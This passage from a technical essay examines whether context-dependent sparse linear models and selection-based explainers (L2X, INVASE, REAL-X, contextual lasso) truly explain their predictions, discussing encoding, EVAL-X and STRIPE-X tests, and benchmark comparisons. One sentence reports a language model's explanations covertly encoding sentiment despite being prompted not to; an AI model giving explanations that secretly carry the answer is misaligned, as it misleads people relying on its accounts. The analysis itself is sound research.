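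Nearby cases can sometimes reasonably appear in both the training and test sets. Someone pricing flats in Beijing will mostly deal with neighbourhoods where earlier sales are available, so a random split is reasonable if market conditions stay similar. On the news data, where the context is only a broad category and can't identify an article, the contextual lasso lost its lead in accuracy but kept its lead in sparsity.

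### Rankings that change between papers

Researchers who propose a method usually run the comparison themselves, and their method usually wins. For example, LLSPIN has the best median rank of 13 methods in the study by Yang and colleagues. But in the tests by Thompson and colleagues, it has the highest error on the news data and the second-highest, after the lasso, on the energy and Beijing data.

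The reversal is partly explained by Thompson and colleagues' datasets, which had far more cases and far fewer features, and by LLSPIN's nonzero coefficients, which can't change with the context. But after tuning, LLSPIN also kept 24.5 of 25 energy features and all 51 news features, so it had almost none of the sparsity that had helped it on the small datasets. Careless tuning isn't the obvious cause, because Thompson and colleagues used the original code and widened the range of penalties.

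Two groups tested the contextual lasso on Beijing sales data from the same source. Its original paper reports a relative loss equivalent to an R² of about 0.50, since R² is one minus the relative loss for squared error. Sristi and colleagues got an R² of 0.462 for the contextual lasso, 0.531 for their weighted gates and 0.398 for the unweighted ones. The two groups used different sets of features, so their results aren't strictly comparable.

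The baselines differ even more. Thompson and colleagues' deep network has an R² of about 0.485. Sristi and colleagues' prediction model without feature selection reaches only 0.213 even when it receives the location, slightly less than the lasso's 0.227. They chose a linear prediction model for this dataset and kept the architecture the same across methods where possible, so this baseline was probably linear too. Their result shows that location-dependent coefficients help, but not that a sparse linear model matches a good black box.

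On heart disease, weighted gates classified 89.23% of patients correctly with 6.5 features on average. The network with shared gates and access to the context reached 87.88% with 18 features. The standard version of this dataset has 303 patients, so the difference is about four people. Sristi and colleagues chose their settings by cross-validated performance, which can make the reported cross-validated accuracy too high. In the comparison at equal feature counts, the lasso has the same result and spread for heart disease as for digits, which looks like a copying error.

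A method's developers have even more influence over the results of simulations, because they choose the formula that generates the data. Xu and colleagues compared NIMO with five other methods on three artificial problems with 200 training cases each. With 50 features, NIMO's squared error was 0.38, compared with 1.74 for LassoNet, 6.31 for mesomorphic networks, 13.12 for the lasso and 13.72 for a plain network. They had generated the data by multiplying linear terms by nonlinear corrections, which is the form NIMO uses. When they used a sum of squares, which NIMO can't represent, NIMO did poorly until they added squared features by hand. NIMO was about as accurate as the other methods on two real datasets and the most accurate on a third.

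### Comparison with current models for tables

Researchers have long disagreed about whether readable models have to be less accurate. Leo Breiman argued in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001) that accurate prediction generally requires complicated models. Cynthia Rudin replied in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that there is often no such trade-off for tabular data with meaningful features.

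The news data support Rudin, since the ordinary lasso's relative loss is within 0.02 of the best method's. The energy and Beijing data support Breiman on fixed linear models, because the lasso is far behind there even after some allowance for the random splits. A coefficient network closes that gap by picking a short formula for each case, but the network itself may be as complicated as the black box it replaces.

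How much accuracy a user gives up also depends on the best available alternative. Yang et al. and Kadra et al. compared their models with boosted trees, long the standard choice for tables, but Thompson et al., Sristi et al. and Xu et al. did not. None of the five groups included a tabular foundation model, the kind of pretrained network on which Eisenberg et al. built their local elastic nets.

These models have raised the standard considerably. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann et al., 2025) reported that TabPFN, a model pretrained on artificial tables, took 2.8 seconds to beat a combination of the strongest earlier methods tuned for four hours. This result was for classification on datasets with up to 10,000 cases. *TabArena* (Erickson et al., 2025), a benchmark with 51 datasets, confirmed that foundation models do best on small tables. Boosted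 trees remained strong, and other neural networks caught up with them when several networks were combined and given more computing time.

TabPFN-2.5, released in November 2025, accepts up to 50,000 cases and 2,000 features. All four real training sets that Thompson and colleagues used would fit, since the largest has about 24,000 articles. Comparing TabPFN-2.5 with a three-coefficient model on those datasets, with the energy readings split by time and the Parkinson's recordings split by patient, would show how much accuracy the sparse model now loses. An analyst can run the same check on a new problem by fitting both models to the same training data, limiting the sparse model to the number of features a reader will accept, and comparing their errors.

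## Whether the remaining coefficients explain the prediction

An analyst who gives up some accuracy for a sparse linear model does so to get an explanation of each prediction. The argument that the model provides one has three steps:

1. The prediction is exactly a weighted sum of a few features.
2. A person can read that sum.
3. The person therefore knows why the model made the prediction.

The first step is true by construction. The second is mostly true, since people can reproduce the predictions of short linear models better than those of long ones. The third doesn't follow from the other two, because it also requires the answer to depend mainly on the values of the selected features. A coefficient network usually receives far more than those few values, so it can compute the answer from its whole input and pass that answer on through the choice, sign or size of the coefficients. Researchers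 call this encoding. In that case the sum is still exact, but it only reproduces an answer the network has already computed.

### One cell out of 49

NGSLL separated the digits 0–4 from 5–9 with 99.4% accuracy using one nonzero coefficient, and this result is a good test of the third step. Yoshikawa and Iwata shrank each image to a grid of 7 × 7 cells, so each prediction uses a single cell. An ordinary network of similar design reached 99.2% from the full images, while the lasso, limited to one cell, reached 52.3%.

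The brightness of a single cell can't separate the two groups that well. NGSLL's coefficient network, however, receives the full image, and the prediction formula shows how the answer can get through. With one nonzero coefficient and no intercept, the prediction is

ŷ = xⱼβⱼ.

The cell values lie between 0 and 1, so whenever the selected cell isn't empty, the score ŷ has the same sign as βⱼ, and that sign determines the predicted class. The value of a non-empty cell affects only the size of the score. With a coefficient of −8, a cell value of 0.6 gives a score of −4.8 and a value of 0.1 gives −0.8, and the prediction is "0–4" in both cases.

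The coefficient network must then have classified the image before it set the coefficient. This is an inference from the formula, and Yoshikawa and Iwata do not report it. They note that a correct prediction needs the coefficients on the inked pixels to have the same sign as the label, but they present the selected cells as showing which regions are useful for the prediction.

With five or ten coefficients, the selected cells look more like an explanation because they follow the strokes of the digit. But if the coefficients all have the same sign, that sign again determines the class, so the reader learns where the ink is but not what makes the digit a 3 instead of an 8.

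If each text feature is 1 when a word occurs and 0 when it doesn't, every word that NGSLL selects has the value 1, because NGSLL masks the absent words. The prediction is then the sum of the K coefficients, and the feature values, unlike brightness in images, don't distinguish one selected word from another. The choice of words can still be informative, as when NGSLL picks "far" in a question about a distance.

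### A code made of pixels

The same problem affects methods that select features without producing any coefficients. Two well-known examples are L2X (Jianbo Chen and colleagues, 2018) and INVASE (Jinsung Yoon and colleagues, 2019). In each, a selector network takes the full input and chooses some features, and a predictor network makes the prediction from only those features. Training adjusts both networks together.

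In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) trained L2X to recognise all ten digits from a single pixel per image, with 96.0% accuracy. A selector can achieve this by giving each digit its own pixel, for example the top left corner for every 0 and the top right for every 1. The predictor can then identify the digit from the pixel's position and ignore its brightness.

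Jethani and colleagues prove that the training objective rewards such codes. If the features determine the class, there are at least as many features as classes, and the penalty grows with the number of selected features, then the best solution selects at most one feature per case. There are p + 1 ways to select at most one of p features, which is enough to give every class its own selection. Any solution that selects more features incurs a larger penalty and can't predict better.

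A second result extends this to uncertain outcomes, where the selector has to pass on a list of probabilities instead of a class. There are 307,721 ways to select at most two of 784 pixels, so the selection can encode that many different lists. Tabular data usually has fewer features, but there are still 2,626 ways to select at most three of 25.

These results describe the best possible solution, which training may not find. In the digit experiment, INVASE selected much the same pixels for every digit. Another jointly trained method, BASE-X, marked some digits, such as 1 and 7, by selecting few pixels or none.

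### Features that decide which others matter

A selection can also be misleading even when every feature in it is relevant. Jethani and colleagues give the example of patients with chest pain. If troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, is abnormal, a heart scan is informative about the risk of death. If it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. A selector can choose the scan for patients with abnormal troponin and the X-ray for the others without ever selecting troponin itself. The predictor doesn't need it, because the choice of image already reveals whether troponin was abnormal.

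Jethani and colleagues call troponin a control flow feature because it determines which branch of a decision tree applies but has no role within the branch. They prove that if each branch uses a different set of features, the best solution for a jointly trained selector and predictor leaves out the branching features.

Jethani and colleagues tested this on three artificial datasets with 11 features, where the sign of x₁₁ decided which of two formulas produced the outcome. A complete explanation would always include x₁₁. INVASE selected it in 38% to 47% of cases and L2X in 24% to 62%, though in theory neither should have selected it. The researchers attribute these selections to imperfect training in INVASE and to L2X's fixed number of features, which left room for x₁₁.

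NGSLL can make the same omission in text. If it selects only the word "funny", the explanation leaves out the other words that made the coefficient of "funny" positive or negative.

### Scoring selections with an independent predictor

Training a new predictor on the selected features isn't enough to detect a code, because the new predictor can learn the same code. Jethani and colleagues therefore proposed EVAL-X, which trains its predictor on random selections. Each feature has a 50% chance of being included in each training case, regardless of the case's data. The selection then carries no information about the outcome, so the predictor can learn only from the features' values. After training, the analyst gives the predictor the features selected by the method under test and measures its accuracy.

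Jethani and colleagues also turned the test into a training method, REAL-X. Its predictor learns from random selections, as in EVAL-X, and its selector learns to choose a few features from which that predictor does well. BASE-X is their control, with the same training procedure except that the selector and predictor learn together. On the digits, the accuracies in per cent were:

| Method | With its own predictor | Under EVAL-X |
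|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0 | 11.4 |
| INVASE | 93.1 | 50.3 |
| BASE-X | 92.8 | 56.9 |
| REAL-X | 93.8 | 86.7 |

L2X's accuracy falls almost to the 10% expected from guessing. EVAL-X may score L2X too low, though. Random selections from 784 pixels contain about 392 on average and practically never just one, so the predictor has no training on inputs as sparse as L2X's. Jethani and colleagues checked EVAL-X by training 2,048 models, one for every subset of the features, but only on the artificial data with 11 features. There, EVAL-X scored the selections slightly too low and mostly preserved the ranking of the methods.

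In addition to the EVAL-X evaluation on chest X-rays, two radiologists ranked the methods on 50 images by whether the selected regions were sufficient to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, compared with 2.29 for BASE-X, 2.85 for INVASE and 3.57 for L2X.

REAL-X also selected the branching feature in every case on the artificial data, but it selected more irrelevant features than INVASE. On the first dataset, 10.7% of REAL-X's selections were irrelevant, compared with 1.3% of INVASE's.

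### When a selection encodes

Jethani and colleagues showed that encoding happens but didn't define it precisely. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, supply a definition. Let S be the set of selected features and a their values. A selection method encodes if, for some share of cases,

P(y | x_S = a, the method selected S) ≠ P(y | x_S = a).

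The right side is what can be inferred about the outcome from the values alone. If the left side differs from it, the method's choice of features also carries information about the outcome. In one of their examples, a method uses a patient's full record to decide what to display, showing the patient's height if pneumonia is likely and hair colour if it isn't. Neither feature is related to pneumonia, but anyone who knows the rule can infer the diagnosis from which one is displayed.

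Encoding in this sense is possible only when the selected features vary from case to case. LassoNet and gates shared by all cases avoid this problem because they select the same features for every case.

Puli and colleagues also found that EVAL-X isn't a complete remedy. They take three independent coin flips, a, b and c. If c = 1, the outcome equals a with probability 0.9, and if c = 0, it equals b with probability 0.9. The feature c is thus a branching feature. EVAL-X scores an explanation by the average logarithm of the probability that the displayed values give to the true outcome, so a score closer to zero is better:

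| Features displayed | Does it encode? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| always c | no | −0.69 |
| always a | no | −0.61 |
| a if c = 1, b if c = 0 | yes | −0.44 |
| a and c if c = 1, b and c if c = 0 | no | −0.33 |

For the third row, the probability that the outcome equals a, given only the value of a, is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7. But the method displays a only when c = 1, and the outcome then equals a in 90% of cases. The score is therefore 0.9 × ln 0.7 + 0.1 × ln 0.3 ≈ −0.44.

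An explanation with two features can reach the best score without encoding, but if only one feature is allowed, the encoding explanation scores highest. Puli and colleagues prove that only an explanation that doesn't encode can reach the best possible EVAL-X score, but a limit on the number of features can exclude that explanation. A strict sparsity limit can therefore encourage encoding. The same should apply to REAL-X, which optimises this kind of score with a penalty on the number of features.

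*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) exploits this weakness. For each film review, its method picks words typical of the label being conveyed, whether or not they matter in that review. With 10 words per review, EVAL-X's predictor recovered the label 83.7% of the time, and the test did not flag the explanations as encoded.

Puli and colleagues' own test, STRIPE-X, builds on a measure of the extra information in the selection, which is zero only if the method doesn't encode. They prove that STRIPE-X ranks every non-encoding explanation above every encoding one. An explanation that always displays hair colour would therefore rank above one that displays highly informative symptoms but encodes slightly, so a high rank doesn't make an explanation useful. When Puli and colleagues applied the test to film reviews, they found that a language model's explanations encoded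 the sentiment even after they had prompted the model to avoid this.

Another approach restricts the selector's input. *Interpretability in Neural Information Retrieval* (Lyu, 2025) distinguishes leaks of the label from leaks of unselected features and proposes a method that reveals features one at a time. The method chooses each feature using only those it has already revealed, and it can't remove a feature from the selection later. In the chest pain example, it would have to reveal troponin before using the result to choose between the scan and the X-ray.

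### What each design can pass on

A coefficient network can encode the target in more than its selection of features. Jethani and colleagues warn that a network that outputs the parameters of a linear model for each case can encode the target in those parameters. An intercept that varies from case to case can also encode it. The table compares the designs, assuming that conditional gates are used with a linear prediction network.

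| Design | Inputs that determine the linear model | Selection | Coefficient values | Intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLSPIN | all features | yes | only through partly open gates | no |
| NGSLL | original text or image | yes | yes | none |
| Mesomorphic networks | all features | few exact zeros | yes | yes |
| Conditional gates | context | yes | only through partly open gates | no |
| Weighted conditional gates | context | yes | yes | only with an added constant feature |
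| Contextual lasso | context | yes | yes | yes |

LLSPIN shares its coefficients across samples, so it can vary little besides which features it selects, but the selection can be enough to determine the prediction. Suppose two genes are active in every cell, and their shared coefficients are 5 and −5. The gating network can open the first gene's gate for one class and the second gene's for the other. The prediction then has the correct sign whatever the exact activity of either gene. Mesomorphic networks can use the intercept instead, which held almost the entire prediction in Hammer and colleagues' experiment.

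In the last three rows, the linear model depends only on the context z. This doesn't stop the network from passing on an answer, but it limits the answer to what the context can predict. It also removes encoding in the sense of Puli and colleagues if the reader sees the context along with the selected features. The context determines both the selection and the coefficients, so for a known z they add no further information:

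P(y | x_S, z, β(z)) = P(y | x_S, z).

In the coin-flip example, a model with c as its context would select a or b depending on c, just as the encoding explanation in the table does, but the reader would also see c. An explanation that listed the selected features but left out the context would again be an encoding explanation.

### When the intercept predicts alone

A model can satisfy this condition even if its explanatory features contribute nothing. On the energy data, where the median share of nonzero coefficients at night is 0%, at least half of the night-time predictions, and so about a sixth of all predictions, use no sensor at all. All that remains is

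ŷ = β₀(z),

a number that the network computes from the month, the weekday and the hour.

Thompson and colleagues suggest that the house is quiet at night, which may well be true but doesn't explain the predictions. If the model predicts more energy use at 11 pm on a Friday than at 3 am on a Tuesday, the whole difference comes from the intercept, not from any feature. Thompson and colleagues omit the intercept from their formulas and show it only for the Beijing prices, as a fourth map next to those for the elevator, the floor and the renovation. Their sparsity figures count only explanatory features, so the average of 2.8 excludes the intercept, which may be the most complicated part of the model.

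The intercept is harmless if it is a plain baseline. In the Beijing model, it represents the general price level at each location, and a buyer comparing flats in the same neighbourhood can ignore it. The intercept becomes a problem when the context alone predicts most of the outcome, as age and sex probably do in the Parkinson's data.

An analyst can measure how much the context predicts by splitting the variance of the predictions:

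Var(ŷ) = Var(E[ŷ | z]) + E[Var(ŷ | z)].

The first term is variation between contexts, and the second is variation within a context, which only the explanatory features can produce. If the two terms are 90 and 10, a tenth of the variation in the predictions remains once the context is fixed, and the displayed features account for it. The contextual lasso allows a second check because its path of budgets ends at zero, where the model has no features left. If the budget doesn't constrain the intercept, the error of the zero-budget model shows how well the context predicts alone. Thompson and colleagues report neither this error nor the two variance terms.

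Al-Shedivat and colleagues' countermeasure, which applies one case's coefficients to the features of other cases, detects the same problem. It would also detect the problem in NGSLL with a single cell. Applying the coefficients for an image of a 3 to an image of an 8 leaves the predicted class at "0–4" whenever the 8 has ink in that cell.

### Plotting the whole coefficient function

Supporters of separate contextual features have a good reply to the objection that the network's reasoning is hidden. If there are only one or two contextual features, a reader can plot every coefficient against them. Six maps describe the Beijing model completely, one for each of the five coefficients and one for the intercept. Anyone with these maps can reproduce every prediction without the network. No such maps exist for LLSPIN and NGSLL.

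The reply works for Beijing but not for many other problems. The energy model has 25 coefficients and an intercept for each of the 840 combinations of month, weekday and hour, so a full description contains 21,840 numbers. An analyst can plot the coefficients against the hour and average over the months and weekdays, but the average can hide a coefficient that is positive in winter and negative in spring. When the context is a satellite image, an analyst can't make even these partial plots.

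A complete set of maps also shows only what the model does, not why the elevator coefficient is zero in central Beijing or why the price level is high in a particular district. A person can learn from the maps how the model arrives at a price, which isn't possible with most neural networks, but they need evidence from outside the model to learn why flats cost what they do.

### Testing coefficients on other inputs

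When plots aren't possible, researchers test whether the coefficients predict the model's output on other inputs. A common faithfulness test removes a feature and checks whether the prediction changes by as much as the explanation implies. In a coefficient network, if the coefficients stay fixed, setting xⱼ to zero changes the prediction by exactly xⱼβⱼ, so every model passes. The test is informative only if the analyst reruns the whole network on the changed input, which recomputes the coefficients.

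Suppose a network computes the product x₁x₂ and outputs the coefficients (1, 0) at the input (4, 1). Setting x₂ to 0 leaves the prediction at 4 if the coefficients stay fixed, but changes it to 0 if the full network runs again. The two tests agree if the coefficients depend only on a separate context.

Kadra and colleagues compared mesomorphic networks with post hoc methods such as SHAP and LIME on artificial data and found that the networks' explanations were competitive on several measures of explanation quality. This is evidence that the coefficients often rank features sensibly. But an average score over a dataset can be high even when some individual explanations are wrong, and on artificial data with a few well-behaved features, the network gains little from encoding its prediction in the choice of coefficients.

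Their half-moon experiment is a better test for encoding, although they didn't design it as one. They used each point's linear model to classify its neighbours, and it was right 84% of the time. If the coefficients had only passed on the original point's class, the model would have given every neighbour the same class and been right 50% of the time, so the feature values mattered. The same test would be easy to run on NGSLL's digits.

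Coefficients can pass tests on average and still change a lot when the input changes slightly. In *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models* (2019), Haizhong Zheng, Earlence Fernandes and Atul Prakash attacked self-explaining networks, whose training includes a penalty for unstable coefficients. They made small changes to the inputs that considerably altered the explanation but not the predicted class. The penalty keeps the coefficients steady when the concepts change slightly. The weakness was in the part of the network that computes the concepts from the image, which the penalty doesn't stabilize.

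### Training the same network twice

An explanation should also not depend on chance during training. Neural networks start from random weights, and two runs on the same data can end with different coefficients but similar accuracy. To test this, Thompson and colleagues trained the contextual lasso twice on each of ten artificial datasets, using different starting weights, and measured the share of explanatory features that one network selected and the other didn't.

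The disagreement was largest when the sample was small or there were many features. With 50 explanatory and five contextual features, the two networks agreed almost entirely once the sample reached 10,000 cases. With 50 features, the disagreement first rose and then fell as the sample grew. Thompson and colleagues attribute the low initial disagreement to the very sparse models that the network learns from small samples.

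Their measure makes disagreement look small when models are sparse. Suppose each network selects five of 50 features for a case. If the selections have no feature in common, the networks disagree about 10 features, and the measure is 10/50, or 0.2. A reader might take that for good agreement. If the selections share four features, the measure is 0.04. Dividing by the number of features that at least one network selected, instead of by 50, would give 1 in the first example and 0.33 in the second.

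The test also covers only one source of variation. Both networks train on the same cases, so the test doesn't show how the selection would change with a new sample. It compares which features the networks select, but not their coefficients. For real data, an analyst could retrain the network on random resamples of the cases. With the Parkinson's recordings, this would mean resampling whole patients, since 84 recordings of one person provide much less independent information than recordings of 84 people.

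### Correlated features

The energy data contain temperature and humidity readings from many rooms of one house, and these readings tend to rise and fall together. If two sensors are nearly interchangeable, the contextual lasso may select either one. Its selection varies with the context, so it could use the kitchen sensor at noon and the living room sensor at 6 pm. A reader would think that different rooms matter at different times of day, although the switch might have no meaning. Retraining the model can reveal this if the switch happens at different hours in different runs.

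Even a stable and accurate coefficient can suggest the wrong conclusion. *Explainable AI needs formalization* points out that the weights of a linear model can assign importance to suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the outcome. Suppose that energy use y equals the heat from cooking, c. A kitchen sensor measures cooking plus sunshine, k = c + s, and an outdoor sensor measures only the sunshine, s. If cooking and sunshine are independent, the outdoor reading is unrelated to energy use. Yet the best linear model is

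y = k − s,

with a coefficient of −1 on the outdoor sensor. The model needs this sensor to remove the sunshine from the kitchen reading. A reader who concludes that sunny days reduce energy use would be mistaken.

Post hoc methods don't avoid the problem. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists SHAP, LIME, integrated gradients and counterfactual explanations among the methods that give suppressors nonzero importance. A sparsity limit can remove the outdoor sensor, but the model then predicts from a kitchen reading that still includes the effect of the sunshine. A coefficient still gives the change in the prediction when one feature changes and the others stay the same, but it doesn't show whether that feature is related to the outcome by itself.

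### Confidence intervals for coefficients

Ordinary regression software reports a range of plausible values for each coefficient, but a map from a coefficient network usually shows a single estimate at each point, even where few cases support it.

Max Farrell, Tengyuan Liang and Sanjog Misra derived intervals for summaries of such maps in *Deep Learning for Individual Heterogeneity* (2020). They too let a neural network output the parameters of a simple model as functions of the context. Their method estimates an average, such as the average elevator premium across all sales. It trains the network on one part of the data and then calculates for each remaining case

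ψᵢ = β(zᵢ) + Λ(zᵢ)⁻¹ xᵢ (yᵢ − xᵢ·β(zᵢ)), with Λ(z) = E[x xᵀ | z].

Here x includes a constant 1 for the intercept. The first part is the network's estimate, and the second part corrects it using the prediction error for the case. The average of the ψᵢ estimates the average coefficients. The 95% interval for each coefficient is its average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is the standard deviation of the coefficient's ψᵢ divided by the square root of the number of cases.

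In a model with one feature, no intercept and E[x² | z] = 1, suppose the true coefficient is 2 everywhere but the network has shrunk it to 1.5. The average correction is E[x(2x − 1.5x)] = 0.5, which brings the estimate back to 2. If the true coefficient is 0.1 and the network has set it to zero, the correction restores the 0.1. The interval can therefore account, at least on average, for shrinkage and for features the network has wrongly removed.

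The method requires the features to vary enough within each context, because otherwise Λ(z) has no inverse. In a district without elevators, neither the method nor the network can estimate the premium. The method also requires the network's coefficients to approach the true ones fairly quickly as the data grow, which no theorem yet guarantees for the contextual lasso.

The interval for a citywide average is also of little use for judging a coefficient at one address. The Bayesian tree ensembles of Ghosh and colleagues give a range for each coefficient in each context, but they aren't neural networks. An analyst can retrain the contextual lasso on 100 resamples and count how often the elevator coefficient is zero at that address. If it is zero in 60 runs and positive in 40, a buyer who sees only the zero on a map can't tell how uncertain it is.
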